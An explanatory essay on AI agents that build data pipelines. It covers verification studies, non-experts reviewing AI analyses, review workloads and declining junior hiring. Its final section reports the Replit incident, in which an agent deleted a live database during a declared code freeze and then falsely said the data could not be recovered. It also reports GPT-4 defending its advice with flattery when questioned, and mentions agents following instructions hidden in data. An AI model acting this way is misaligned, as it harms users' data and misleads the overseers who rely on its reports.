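A test of this idea used Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 database questions from BIRD. The model answered each question in three ways: by writing SQL straight away, by summarising the steps first, and by writing a contract first. A program compared each query with the benchmark's correct one to find differences such as a missing filter or the wrong join.

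| Method | Correct answers | Traces that passed | Correct answers with a failed trace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQL straight away | 20 | 39 | 11 (55.0%) |
| Summary, then SQL | 22 | 43 | 13 (59.1%) |
| Contract, then SQL | 24 | 40 | 11 (45.8%) |

About half of the correct answers came from queries that failed the trace check. Dutta and Moharir conclude that checking answers alone overstates an agent's reliability. They also warn that their program can reject a correct query because it is written differently from the benchmark's, so some of those failures are false alarms. With so few correct answers, the percentages are very uncertain. The 45.8%, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 25.6% to 67.2%, so the experiment can't show that contracts help.

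But the table also shows that passing the trace check barely predicted whether an answer was correct. Across the three methods, 31 of the 122 traces that passed (25%) gave the correct answer, compared with 35 of the 178 that failed (20%). Errors in BIRD's answer key may explain part of this, and the check may also overlook details such as the exact value in a filter. Comparing the computation with the request is still a good idea, but this version of the check isn't ready to replace a reviewer.

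It also relied on a correct query for every question, which the shops don't have. Without one, software can compare the agent's query only with the agent's own contract. It would detect a mismatch if the contract excluded test orders and the query didn't. If the agent failed to account for test orders, neither would exclude them, and the software would find no mismatch. A specialist could fix this by writing the contract for revenue once, much as she would write an entry in a semantic layer.

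### Human reviewers also miss defects

A fair objection is that this comparison assumes an unrealistically good expert reviewer. Panko's review showed that a lone inspector misses most of the errors in software. In Zhou's system, code that a person had written and everyone trusted left out data from one of the telescope's three detectors and combined measurement errors incorrectly. The gate and the reviewer missed these problems because they check only new or changed tools. A person noticed them, and the coding agent fixed them.

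*A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes one case in which a developer approved 163 lines of AI-written code that had passed automatic checks, but a later structured review raised two serious problems. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Several praised the AI reviewers for opening the published code and finding errors in it, and one remarked that a human reviewer wouldn't have looked at the raw code. These comments show that AI reviewers can find errors that people would miss, but they don't show how often.

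People also catch errors that automatic checks miss. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026), researchers inspected model-written changes to open-source software by hand and found incorrect code that had passed the projects' own tests. None of these studies compared specialists and models directly by giving them the same tools to review. If specialists caught fewer than 46 of Zhou's 47 defects but rejected far fewer than 40 of the 69 sound changes, a firm might reasonably use both.

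A model may well read a long query better than a specialist, since it doesn't get tired or skip the boring parts. But the specialist can find out things that aren't in the code or the brief. She can ask the manager whether test orders count, or look up Adelaide's takings in the shop's own records. If the chain can pay for only one afternoon of her time, she should probably use it to agree the definitions and work out a few days' totals by hand, so that the agent's tests have correct answers to check against.

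## Can users find mistakes in code they cannot read?

If no specialist checks the revenue pipeline, the manager is the last person who could catch a wrong number. She can't read the query, but an agent can describe it to her in plain English, and she knows her shops. People who favour direct access hope this is enough for her to spot mistakes.

### Eight flawed analyses

*Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) tested whether users can find mistakes in code they cannot read. Its ten participants worked in marketing, sales or business development. All had degrees and used marketing data at least once a month, but none had worked in programming or data science. Each person judged eight analyses of 27 weeks of data from an imaginary television company, seeing only a description of the methods and results in ordinary language. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, had written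 and run the code for each analysis and then written the description.

Participants had good reasons to check carefully. A highlighted note with every task warned them that the AI's work often had mistakes, some hard to notice. The three best performers would receive a $6 bonus on top of the $8 fee. Participants also had to restate each method in their own words before listing its shortcomings, so they couldn't skim the text.

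Virk and Liu found at least one flaw in every analysis. They call a flaw safety-critical if missing it could lead to a bad decision.

| Request | A flaw in the AI's answer | Knowledge that helps to spot it | Safety-critical? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choose the model that best predicts sales | It reports an error of about 134 million without explaining whether that is good | Technical, or just critical thinking | Yes |
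| Find how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200 | It tests only $1,000 | Technical, or just critical thinking | Yes |
| Adjust the factors that drive sales to maximise them | It also adjusts how often people see a competitor's online adverts | Marketing | Yes |
| Explain sudden peaks in sales | It ignores holidays | Marketing | No |

Participants didn't find any flaw consistently, and all ten missed some of the safety-critical ones. Together they identified 79 flaws, 72.2% of which involved technical content, so they could make valid criticisms without technical training. But many of these flaws were each noticed by only one person. The shop chain has only one manager, who would probably miss many of the flaws that a group of ten would catch.

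### Why people miss flaws they could understand

Participants noticed wrong statements more often than missing ones. A forgotten step leaves nothing on the page to react to. When the AI chose new variables for predicting sales, for example, nobody named any others it should have added.

A description of the manager's first revenue query might read "adds up the amount of every order for each shop and date". This is true, so to object she would have to realise that "every order" includes test orders and that the dates may be wrong for Adelaide. The sentence "this total includes test orders" would be much easier to question, but an agent that hasn't thought of test orders won't write it.

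Participants also failed to apply knowledge they already had. People in marketing know that holidays affect sales, yet most participants didn't mention them when they read the analysis of sales peaks. Virk and Liu think people have difficulty using familiar knowledge in an unfamiliar technical setting. Participants often discussed a method in general terms instead of examining its steps. One marketing associate approved of "pitting two models against each other" and saw no obvious deficiencies.

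That analysis measured each model's accuracy by its mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predicted and actual sales. The better model's error was 133,936,095. The square root of this, about 11,600, is in the same units as sales, so a reader could compare it with a normal week. The description didn't include that figure, and a marketing professional has no reason to know the conversion. A chief marketing officer complained that there was no data or illustration to support the results and that readers were "just supposed to trust" them. Some other criticisms were wrong, such as one manager's view that testing a model should use more data than training it.

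### Clearer steps and more choices

Virk and Liu then recruited 18 more people and changed the descriptions. They suspected that readers overlooked the AI's decisions in long paragraphs, so they divided each description into labelled steps. They also suspected that readers accepted decisions because they couldn't think of other options, so half of the descriptions each person saw listed two plausible alternatives for each step.

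With the steps, people noticed only one flaw much more often, the analysis that tested a single price instead of the whole range. Eight of nine people noticed it in the version with steps, compared with five of ten in the first survey and four of nine in the version that also showed alternatives. Virk and Liu say this flaw was relatively obvious and the alternatives may have overwhelmed readers. But the groups are so small that, if presentation made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one between eight of nine and five of ten would still occur by chance about 14% of the time.

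On four of the eight tasks, however, readers who saw the alternatives found the most flaws by a large margin, even though the flaws usually had nothing to do with the alternatives. Perhaps seeing other options made people think harder in general. Some participants recognised when an alternative was better than the AI's choice and others didn't, and neither professional experience nor time spent on the task explained the difference. A shop chain therefore can't assume that an experienced or careful manager will be good at checking the AI's work.

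The second survey also used newly generated analyses, so the new format may not explain all of the improvement. The model is also old, and a current one would probably avoid several of these flaws, but that wouldn't make readers better at finding the rest.

Other features of the study probably made checking easier than it would be in practice. Virk and Liu corrected the descriptions by hand where they didn't match the code, while a real agent might describe its own query wrongly. They also ignored errors visible only in the code, because no reader of a description could find them. But the participants were judging an imaginary company's data, whereas the manager knows roughly what Adelaide takes on a Tuesday. Virk and Liu acknowledge that people might detect more errors in their usual work.

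### A larger trial with consultants

A much larger experiment gave more encouraging results. In the spring of 2024, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues had consultants at Boston Consulting Group attempt data science tasks beyond their normal work (*GenAI as an Exoskeleton*). Half were given ChatGPT with GPT-4 and a short training session in it. The others were trained to use Google and programming websites. The main results cover 487 people who each completed two of three tasks.

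One task included checking an AI's recommendations for a statistical analysis and interpreting the output of models. Consultants with ChatGPT scored 12 percentage points below the company's data scientists, who worked without AI, while those without it scored 32 points below. The researchers had designed the tasks so that ChatGPT would get them wrong on its own, so the consultants who used it must have contributed something. Those who were already comfortable with coding came within about five points of the data scientists.

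So non-specialists can do a good deal of technical checking with help. But the consultants had 90 minutes for each task and knew someone would grade their answers. A manager reading the revenue table before the shops open will probably spend a minute or two on it. The score also combined several skills, so it doesn't measure what share of the AI's errors people caught.

After the experiment, the consultants who had used ChatGPT were worse than the others at predicting which problems GPT-4 could solve, because they were more overconfident in it. They were also no better at answering technical questions without it. The manager may therefore use an agent for months without becoming a better judge of its work.

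### People who can read code often just run it

It would be unfair to expect the manager to check more carefully than people who program. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) examines how scientists who write code decide whether to accept an AI's work. In a 2025 survey, 527 scientists each described one recent task and how they judged the result, and 506 accounts had enough detail to analyse. Most of the scientists worked at American universities, and half had at least six years of programming experience. The most common task was preparing data, which is also much of what a pipeline does.

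| How they judged the AI's work | Share of accounts |
| --- | --- |
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected its output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a chart it produced | 16.2% |
| Compared the result with a known one | 7.5% |
| Used automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked another person to review it | 2.0% |

The shares overlap because many people used more than one method. Programming experience made little difference to which methods people reported or how many, but scientists with less than about four years' experience tended to trust the AI more than themselves to do the task, while those with more experience tended to trust themselves more. People's confidence in their own checking was more closely related to how much they trusted the tool and themselves, and had no reliable connection with the checks they reported.

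These are memories of a single task, so people may have done checks they didn't mention. Still, one scientist said that the longer and more complicated a job became, the less they read the code and the more they just ran it. Another said they accepted charts "immediately". Looking at a chart is enough to check that its bars are blue, but a table of revenue looks the same whether or not it includes test orders.

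In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 162 users of AI coding tools, divided equally into non-developers, novices and professionals. All three groups tended to agree that AI-written code could look right while hiding deeper problems, and all tended to judge it by running it. But about 45% of professionals said they always checked the code before using it, and the only people who said they never did were non-developers.

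Non-developers were also more likely than professionals to ask the AI for another attempt instead of finding the fault themselves, and to give up because they couldn't understand the code. When Fawzy and colleagues accounted for how much people used AI and how much they programmed without it, regular programming without AI predicted how often someone checked, but being a professional no longer did. Warning the manager that agents make mistakes may therefore achieve little, since non-developers already know this and lack the means to act on it.

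Being able to read code doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, gave 20 people who knew SQL a set of 12 database questions. Half wrote the queries by hand, and half used a tool that turned questions into SQL with GPT-4o and let them inspect and edit the result. The group with the tool finished each query 31% faster but got 46% right, compared with 64% for the group writing by hand. With so few people, the difference in accuracy could be due to chance. Most of the wrong answers were silent failures, and participants' positive remarks while they worked didn't reliably predict whether they were right. Ipeirotis and Zheng say it is still an open question how people who can't read SQL would check such queries.

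### Interfaces that help people check

*MUSE* (2026) describes an interface that divides a data agent's run into stages and lets the user view each one at five levels of detail, from a title to the raw code. The interface puts a warning on any step that looks suspicious. The user can ask for an explanation of the warning and choose from several suggested fixes, and the interface passes the choice to the agent.

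Fifteen people each built two prediction pipelines using one of three interfaces. Six of them considered themselves experts in using agents. One group saw only the agent's raw logs. Another saw summaries at three levels, with warnings but no built-in way to act on them. The third used MUSE. A task counted as a success only if the pipeline ran and the researchers judged that it prepared the data and used its model correctly.

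| Interface | Successful tasks | Warnings fixed, on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw logs | 5 of 10 | No warnings available |
| Summaries and warnings | 9 of 10 | 0.8 |
| MUSE | 9 of 10 | 2.8 |

All seven failed tasks had reached the 30-minute limit, so this may be weaker support for clear summaries than it appears. The experiment may mainly show that people finish sooner when they don't have to search through logs. MUSE users were the most confident in their results, but people with the simpler summaries succeeded just as often.

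The types of warning matter more for the shops. In 56% of the warnings, the agent had assumed something about the data without verifying it, such as what a column contains. Participants took no action on most warnings about the meaning of data, revising the pipeline for two and asking about one. They requested seven revisions in response to warnings about method, which usually had an obvious fix. The manager might accept a suggestion to test a forecast on more data but ignore a warning that the agent had assumed "amount" meant revenue. A question she can answer from her own experience, such as "Should staff test orders count as sales?", might get more attention, though the study didn't test this.

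MUSE can also write a script to verify a number the user highlights. In an invented example, a sales manager asks it to recompute a forecasting model's accuracy score, gets the same score and feels reassured. But recomputing a number checks only the arithmetic, so it wouldn't reveal whether an agent had chosen the wrong sales figure.

Ipeirotis and Zheng review several older designs for checking database queries. DIY breaks a query into steps and shows the result of each on a small sample database, although some users struggled to follow its explanations of joins. MISP has the user confirm parts of the query. SQLucid combines plain-language explanations with highlighting that links them to the query, and lets people edit it. In a 30-person study, participants completed 85% of tasks correctly with SQLucid, 67% with DIY and 56% with MISP. SQLucid also narrowed the gap between novices and experts.

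These results may not carry over to harder mistakes. Ning and colleagues used errors made by more advanced systems to test three ways of helping people correct queries, including step-by-step explanations. According to Ipeirotis and Zheng, none of them was significantly faster or more accurate overall than editing the SQL directly. Non-experts found the step-by-step explanations the most useful, while conversations with the system often introduced new errors.

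The wish for concrete data suggests another approach. One of the scientists in O'Brien and colleagues' survey tested AI-written code on two small invented files for which the right answer was easy to work out. The shop manager could do something similar if the agent showed her how the revenue pipeline had treated individual sales:

| What happened | Day in the revenue table | Amount counted |
| --- | --- | --- |
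| Adelaide sold a $40 mug at 9:00 on Tuesday | Monday | $40 |
| Another shop sold a $60 jacket at noon on Tuesday | Tuesday | $60 |
| Staff placed a $25 test order on Tuesday | Tuesday | $25 |

The manager can find two errors without knowing any SQL, but choosing which sales to check is difficult. A random sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one sale made before 9:30 if those make up 10% of Adelaide's sales, but only an 18% chance of including a test order if those make up 1% of a shop's orders. A specialist, or the company that sells the agent, could list awkward cases that every revenue pipeline has to display, and the manager could judge how the pipeline handled them.

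### Decide before looking, and check outside the chat

The order in which people see information also affects their judgment. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested ways of combining human and AI answers to general questions. When participants saw a model's two candidate answers, they adopted its suggestion 77% of the time if it was correct and 61% of the time if it was wrong. Participants who answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answer did not show this pattern. The questions weren't about data pipelines, but it would take the manager little effort to write down roughly what she expects Adelaide to have taken, or copy the total from the till, before she opens the table.

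Asking the agent whether it is sure may mislead users rather than help them find mistakes. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* reports on a study that logged 4,339 prompts from 72 Boston Consulting Group employees as they used GPT-4 to choose a clothing brand for investment. When the consultants questioned a recommendation, the model typically repeated it with more statistics. If they persisted, it added apologies and flattery but kept the same conclusion.

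Newer models may respond differently, and Walsh doesn't report how often the replies changed anyone's mind. But if the manager gets both the number and its defence from the same chat, she has no independent evidence. The study recommends checking facts outside the conversation and using a separate model to criticise the answer. The shops' printed till total would be better evidence than another explanation from the agent.

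### The Veterans Affairs contracts

In June 2025, the investigative news organisation ProPublica examined an AI tool for identifying contracts that the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) might cancel. Its developer, Sahil Lavingia, had joined the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting initiative of the Trump administration. He could read code, having worked as a software engineer and entrepreneur for nearly 15 years, but he had no experience of health care or government and no formal training in AI. He finished the first version on his second day, with AI helping to write the code.

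The program sent the first 10,000 characters of each contract, about 2,500 words, to an older OpenAI model. It prompted the model first to give details such as the contract's total value, then to classify whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that the VA could do without. The program flagged more than 2,000 contracts.

A person with no technical knowledge could have spotted some of the mistakes. The model valued around 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, a total of over $37 billion, when some were worth as little as $35,000. Anyone who sorted the list by value would have seen $34 million about 1,100 times. The correct values were in public databases, and Lavingia said VA staff later corrected the errors.

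Finding other mistakes required some knowledge of hospitals. ProPublica analyzed the prompts and found instructions to spare "direct patient care" but no adequate explanation of what else that care depends on. The model flagged contracts for internet service as several steps removed from patients. It also flagged a contract for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely, even though it had failed to find any of the contract's details.

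Lavingia could have read every line of his program and still not known what a ceiling lift is for. The prompts included some corrections based on earlier mistakes, but ProPublica found that all of them addressed cases where the tool had flagged too few contracts. Nobody appears to have corrected the tool for flagging essential services by mistake.

The case is weak evidence about AI-written code, because ProPublica traced the errors to the prompts, the older models and the short extracts, and didn't show that the generated code was faulty. ProPublica also couldn't establish how much the tool influenced the VA's decisions. At least two dozen flagged contracts had ended by then, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. But Lavingia said he would "never recommend someone run my code and do what it says", and the VA said its employees, including contracting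 experts, reviewed contracts several times before cancelling them.

It is unclear how well that review worked. VA employees told ProPublica that they often couldn't see who had made the final decision. Before Lavingia arrived, staff sometimes had only hours to defend a contract, and one email limited them to 255 characters. Two senators later asked the VA's inspector general to investigate the cancellations. A hospital employee who can't read Python could explain in a sentence why patients need ceiling lifts, but only if she receives the list with the contract's description and has enough time to reply.

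## What happens to data teams and their skills

Most ways of making an agent's pipeline safe still take some of a specialist's time, for example to define revenue, write a replay test or settle an AI reviewer's objection. Firms therefore have to decide how many specialists to keep and what work to give them.

### What the vendors forecast

Vendors mostly expect agents to write the pipelines while data staff define business terms, set policies and check results, as in the last of Snowflake's five stages. Snowflake's *2026 Predictions* also forecasts that firms will create an "AI quality control function" that monitors agents continuously. It predicts that agents will change work rather than eliminate it, but gives no staffing figures.

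*The dawn of the Data Intelligence Engineer* (Tigani, 2026) gives a more detailed forecast. Tigani is the chief executive of MotherDuck, which also sells software for building pipelines with agents. He describes a marketing manager who notices that more customers are leaving and files a ticket. An analyst picks it up, finds that some data is missing, and files another ticket with a data engineer. The engineer changes the pipeline, tests it and reloads the past data, and then the analyst builds a dashboard. By that time the problem has gone away and the manager has forgotten why she asked. Tigani blames the delay on the handovers rather than on anyone working slowly. He thinks earlier AI assistants helped so little because they sped up some of the steps but left the handovers in place.

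Tigani once considered data teams mostly exempt from the disruption in other software work, but he changed his mind when models improved around the end of 2025. MotherDuck's lead data engineer, Nick Ursa, told him that he now has "no backlog" for the first time in his career. Ursa is also busier than ever, because someone has to decide how much checking each answer needs. He now makes sure that an agent's numbers are right, rather than his own. Tigani calls someone who does this job a data intelligence engineer.

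Ursa co-founded MotherDuck, so his experience may not be typical. It also doesn't show how many people a data team will need. If one person with agents can do the work of both the analyst and the engineer, a firm could cut its team. But if faster answers encourage people to ask questions they used to keep to themselves, the firm could need a data team just as large as before.

Other evidence about the change in daily work is mostly opinion. Snowflake's *Redefining data engineering in the age of AI* presents research by MIT Technology Review in which 81% of executives agreed that AI had radically changed data engineers' work. That figure doesn't measure jobs or hours. Software engineers describe a similar change in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026). One of them summed up the job as "Mostly reading the code and directing AI on the right way".

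### Twice as much to review

Software companies record every change to their code, so researchers can measure how much extra reviewing AI creates. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized company set its engineers a goal of doubling their output within a year by using AI. The company measured output in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code that a colleague normally reviews before it is added to the product.

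*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer's monthly pull requests roughly doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review on average.

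The company coped mainly by having AI do more of the reviewing. The figures in the last column of this table are approximate because they come from applying the reported shares to the growth in volume.

| Type of review | Share of pull requests, before → after | Number, if the total grows from 100 to 310 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An AI review | 19% → 84% | 19 → 260 |
| Any human review | 89% → 68% | 89 → 211 |
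| A human review with a written comment | 39% → 21% | 39 → 65 |
| No human review | 11% → 32% | 11 → 99 |

People commented on more changes than before, but about nine times as many changes went through without any human review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved about twice as many as before without commenting.

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Reversals of earlier changes made up a slightly smaller share of the total, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature. But teams reverse a change only after someone notices a problem, so these measures would miss many silent failures.

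The company gave its developers unlimited AI budgets, so He and colleagues regard their results as closer to an upper bound than an average. Their main estimate of AI's effect on an individual developer's output is 1.46 times, lower than the 2.09 because part of that increase reflects a company-wide trend. In code collections created before 2022, starting to use AI raised output by only about 12%, which could be due to chance, compared with 44% in newer ones. A data team that mostly maintains old pipelines might therefore see a smaller increase in review work. He and colleagues also point out that they didn't measure how much the extra code accomplishes, so doubling the number of changes may not double the amount of useful software.

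The evidence from public code is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined changes at 224 organisations that publish AI software. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI, and typically about eight percentage points fewer of those that did. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source changes made by a person with AI closed without explicit review. Changes from people with little ownership of the code were approved faster than those from core members, even though outsiders' work probably needs more checking. A data team that accepts pipelines from people like the shop manager should watch for the same pattern.

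Working with AI-assisted code may also be harder than it feels. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), 20 developers responded to a touch signal while trying to understand code. Slower responses indicate greater mental effort. The developers responded 11.2% more slowly when they used AI, yet they rated the work as about equally difficult. A manager who relies on reviewers to report overload may therefore find out too late.

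### Fewer jobs for beginners

A firm could keep up with its reviewing by hiring more people. But employment of the youngest workers has fallen in occupations exposed to AI, according to *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The paper uses ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. This left young people's employment in the exposed occupations 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. The shortfall was 15% a year earlier. There is no comparable gap for experienced workers, and the data shows no widespread job losses across the economy. The gap arose mostly because firms hired fewer young people, not because they lost more of those they already employed.

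Remote work, rather than AI, might explain the gap. Many occupations exposed to AI involve desk work that people can do at home, and firms could be avoiding beginners they would have to train over video calls. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this idea with a classification of which jobs people can do remotely and with separate data on remote work from Lambert and Schindler. The gap persisted when they controlled for remote work, so it probably isn't the whole explanation. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates for the original findings, but the gap has continued to widen long after rates peaked.

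Brynjolfsson and colleagues still don't claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the differences began before generative AI, and the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the US and the UK, starting in 2022. ChatGPT didn't come out until the end of November 2022, so something else may have caused part of the early decline.

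The 19% covers many occupations together, so it isn't an estimate for data engineers or analysts. The study's summary, *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), draws a distinction that may be more useful for predicting what happens to them. Employment has fallen among young people whose work depends on codified knowledge, which textbooks and written procedures can teach. It has risen among experienced people whose work depends on tacit knowledge, which comes from practice and mentoring. Data teams need both kinds. A beginner can learn SQL joins from a textbook, but probably learns about the shops' test orders only by working with their data. If data teams follow the wider pattern, they will keep experienced staff and hire fewer beginners who could learn such things on the job.

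### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this could cause trouble later. Engineers automate the tasks they understand well enough, and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when something unusual happens. Unusual cases need more skill than routine ones, but the operator gets little practice because the machine now does the routine work. The first operators of an automated plant can still draw on what they learned when they ran it by hand, but their successors never had that experience. Bainbridge pointed out that a very reliable machine can therefore require the most investment in training, because people so rarely have to step in.

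A data team could get into the same position. Suppose an agent correctly repairs 50 renamed columns. On the 51st repair, the refunds column has disappeared and the agent fills it with zeros. The specialist who must approve the repair hasn't worked on the revenue query for a year, and the previous 50 repairs were fine. Machado's habit of reading every line would keep his knowledge fresh, but it would also use up much of the time the agent saves.

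A data specialist usually has more time to respond to a problem than a chemical plant operator, who may have only minutes to prevent an accident. The specialist can usually take a day, look things up and ask another model for help. But a data pipeline can fail without setting off the kind of alarm a plant has, so she has to notice that something is wrong before she can use her other skills.

Surveys suggest that software developers are already getting less of some kinds of practice. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers reported that with AI they less often stepped through code to see how it ran, read documentation or talked through problems with colleagues. They also reported losing track more often of what their code was supposed to do. But they reported almost no change in how often they found and fixed bugs or solved hard problems on their own, both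 of which are good practice for a reviewer. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64.2% of respondents named declining skills as a challenge of using AI, and the same share named reduced understanding of the code. Both surveys rely on self-reports, so experiments are a better test.

### Experiments on learning with AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study from Anthropic, tested whether AI makes it harder to learn something new at work. The researchers gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. None of the developers had used Trio before. Half could ask a chat assistant, GPT-4o, which was able to write both programs in full. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

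The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. Shen and Tamkin describe this as a 17% difference, although 4.15 out of 27 is about 15%. If AI made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. The AI group wasn't significantly faster on average. However, everyone in it finished both programs, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

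The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill a reviewer most needs. People without AI had run into more errors while working and had to fix them without help. This is much like what Bainbridge argued, but over half an hour.

How people used the AI seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and found six patterns.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
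| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then let it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

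The people in the last row took only four and a half minutes longer than those in the first and scored more than twice as high on the quiz. But the last row had only two people, and all participants chose their own way of working, so those who ask good questions might have done well anyway.

GPT-4o is an old model, and a chat assistant involves the user more than an agent does. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent with 54 computer science students, who built a web version of a game like noughts and crosses. Some used an agent that edited their code directly, while the others used a chatbot that gave only short, general examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students then answered questions about their own code and added new features to it without the agent.

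Students with the agent built more accurate games in less time, but they understood their code much less well. Those who pasted in the instructions and accepted every edit tended to understand least. When they had to extend the code themselves, students in the agent group did slightly better than the chatbot group. Balepur and colleagues attribute this to the agent group's better starting code, because that group did worse once the researchers adjusted for the accuracy of the original game. The adjustment helps measure understanding, but the unadjusted result is also relevant because employers benefit from better starting code.

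Differences in skill were also harder to see with the agent. Students who knew more about web programming built better games with the chatbot, while nearly everyone did well with the agent. Among agent users, the more knowledgeable students still understood their code better. A firm that judges its junior staff by their finished pipelines may therefore have trouble telling which of them could become good reviewers.

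Some evidence suggests that AI doesn't always get in the way of learning. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026), a review, includes a 2023 randomised trial in which learners aged 10 to 17 used Codex, an early code-writing model. It helped them complete tasks and remember what they had learned, without harming their later work by hand. However, children who are learning the basics differ from professionals who are picking up a new library.

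The trials by Shen and Tamkin and by Balepur and colleagues support the part of Bainbridge's argument about newcomers who never build up the skill. Because neither trial followed people for longer than a few hours, they can't show whether an engineer with ten years' experience gets worse at finding faults after several years of supervising agents.

### Where later reviewers would come from

If beginners no longer build pipelines, firms may eventually run short of people who can review them. Suppose a company has 20 data engineers who can review an agent's work. Each year two of them leave and two beginners join, and each beginner needs five years to become a reviewer. If the company stops hiring beginners, it will still have 20 reviewers for five years, because earlier recruits will keep finishing their training. After that it will lose two a year. If it starts hiring beginners again in year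 six, when the first gap appears, they won't be ready until year 11, when only ten reviewers will be left.

One company could fill the gap by hiring from competitors, but this fails if those competitors have also stopped training people. Each company also has a reason to let others do the training, since a beginner can leave for a rival after the company has paid for five years of training.

Ten reviewers may be enough by then. The company that He and colleagues studied already uses AI to review most of its changes, and if AI reviewers keep improving, the need for human reviewers could fall faster than the supply. But a company has to decide whether to hire beginners about five years before it knows how many reviewers it will need.

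Beginners can also learn from AI if they use it well. Shen and Tamkin's high scorers did so, and it took them only a few extra minutes. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development*, 19 of 20 interviewees said they developed their own understanding before they delegated unfamiliar work. However, one developer in the same study built a project with unfamiliar technology and could check how it behaved, but not the underlying code.

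A firm could also require beginners to do some work without AI, but the rule might be hard to enforce. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. When the researchers made the rule stricter in the next pilot, about 25% still broke it.

Bainbridge suggested that operators should regularly run the plant by hand, or practise on a simulator if they couldn't. Data teams could do this easily, because they can copy a pipeline and break the copy without harming anyone. Kothari's 42 faulty pipelines and Zhou's 65 planted defects were made for testing software, but they would also be good exercises for people. A beginner could try to find out why a table shows $675 when the shops took $425. None of these studies tested whether such exercises train good reviewers, and the exercises would mostly teach known faults.

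Reviewers might also come from outside the data team. Someone who has worked in the Adelaide shop already knows about test orders and late payments, and could learn to read SQL with an agent's help. Such a reviewer would suit a job that is mainly deciding what the data should mean, but would be less help with a fault like the duplicate sales within one batch, which a person can find only by understanding how the database processes them.

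Economists would expect a shortage of reviewers to partly correct itself, because higher pay for reviewers would give firms a reason to train more of them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that so far employment has adjusted but base pay has not, so firms may not have that incentive yet. Even when they do, new recruits will need years of practice.

The shop chain is too small to train anyone. When it pays a consultant for half a day to check its revenue pipeline, it relies on skills she probably learned by building pipelines at larger firms. Whether the manager can find someone like her in ten years therefore depends on whom those firms hire now.

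## What the agent may touch and who answers for damage

A consultant who checks the shops' revenue query should also ask what else the agent can reach, because it can do damage even when the revenue table is correct. An agent that builds and runs pipelines holds passwords to live systems, so it can delete or overwrite data, expose customers' details, install unsafe software, follow instructions that a stranger has hidden in the data, or run up a large bill. A wrong number does harm only when somebody acts on it, but these actions can do harm before anyone looks at the agent's results.

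### Replit, July 2025

Replit runs a platform where people describe the software they want and an agent builds it. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was using it to build an app. On the ninth day, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

According to SaaStr, the agent could reach the live data because Replit apps then used a single database for both development and real use. Lemkin's team had never considered that possibility. The team had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change anything, and had warned the agent about it eleven times in capital letters, but Replit had no setting to enforce it.

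When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had panicked after its queries came back empty (Fortune, 2025). Its reply is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can write a convincing but false explanation of its own actions. The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it manually. SaaStr points out that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, and that its false claim nearly prevented the recovery.

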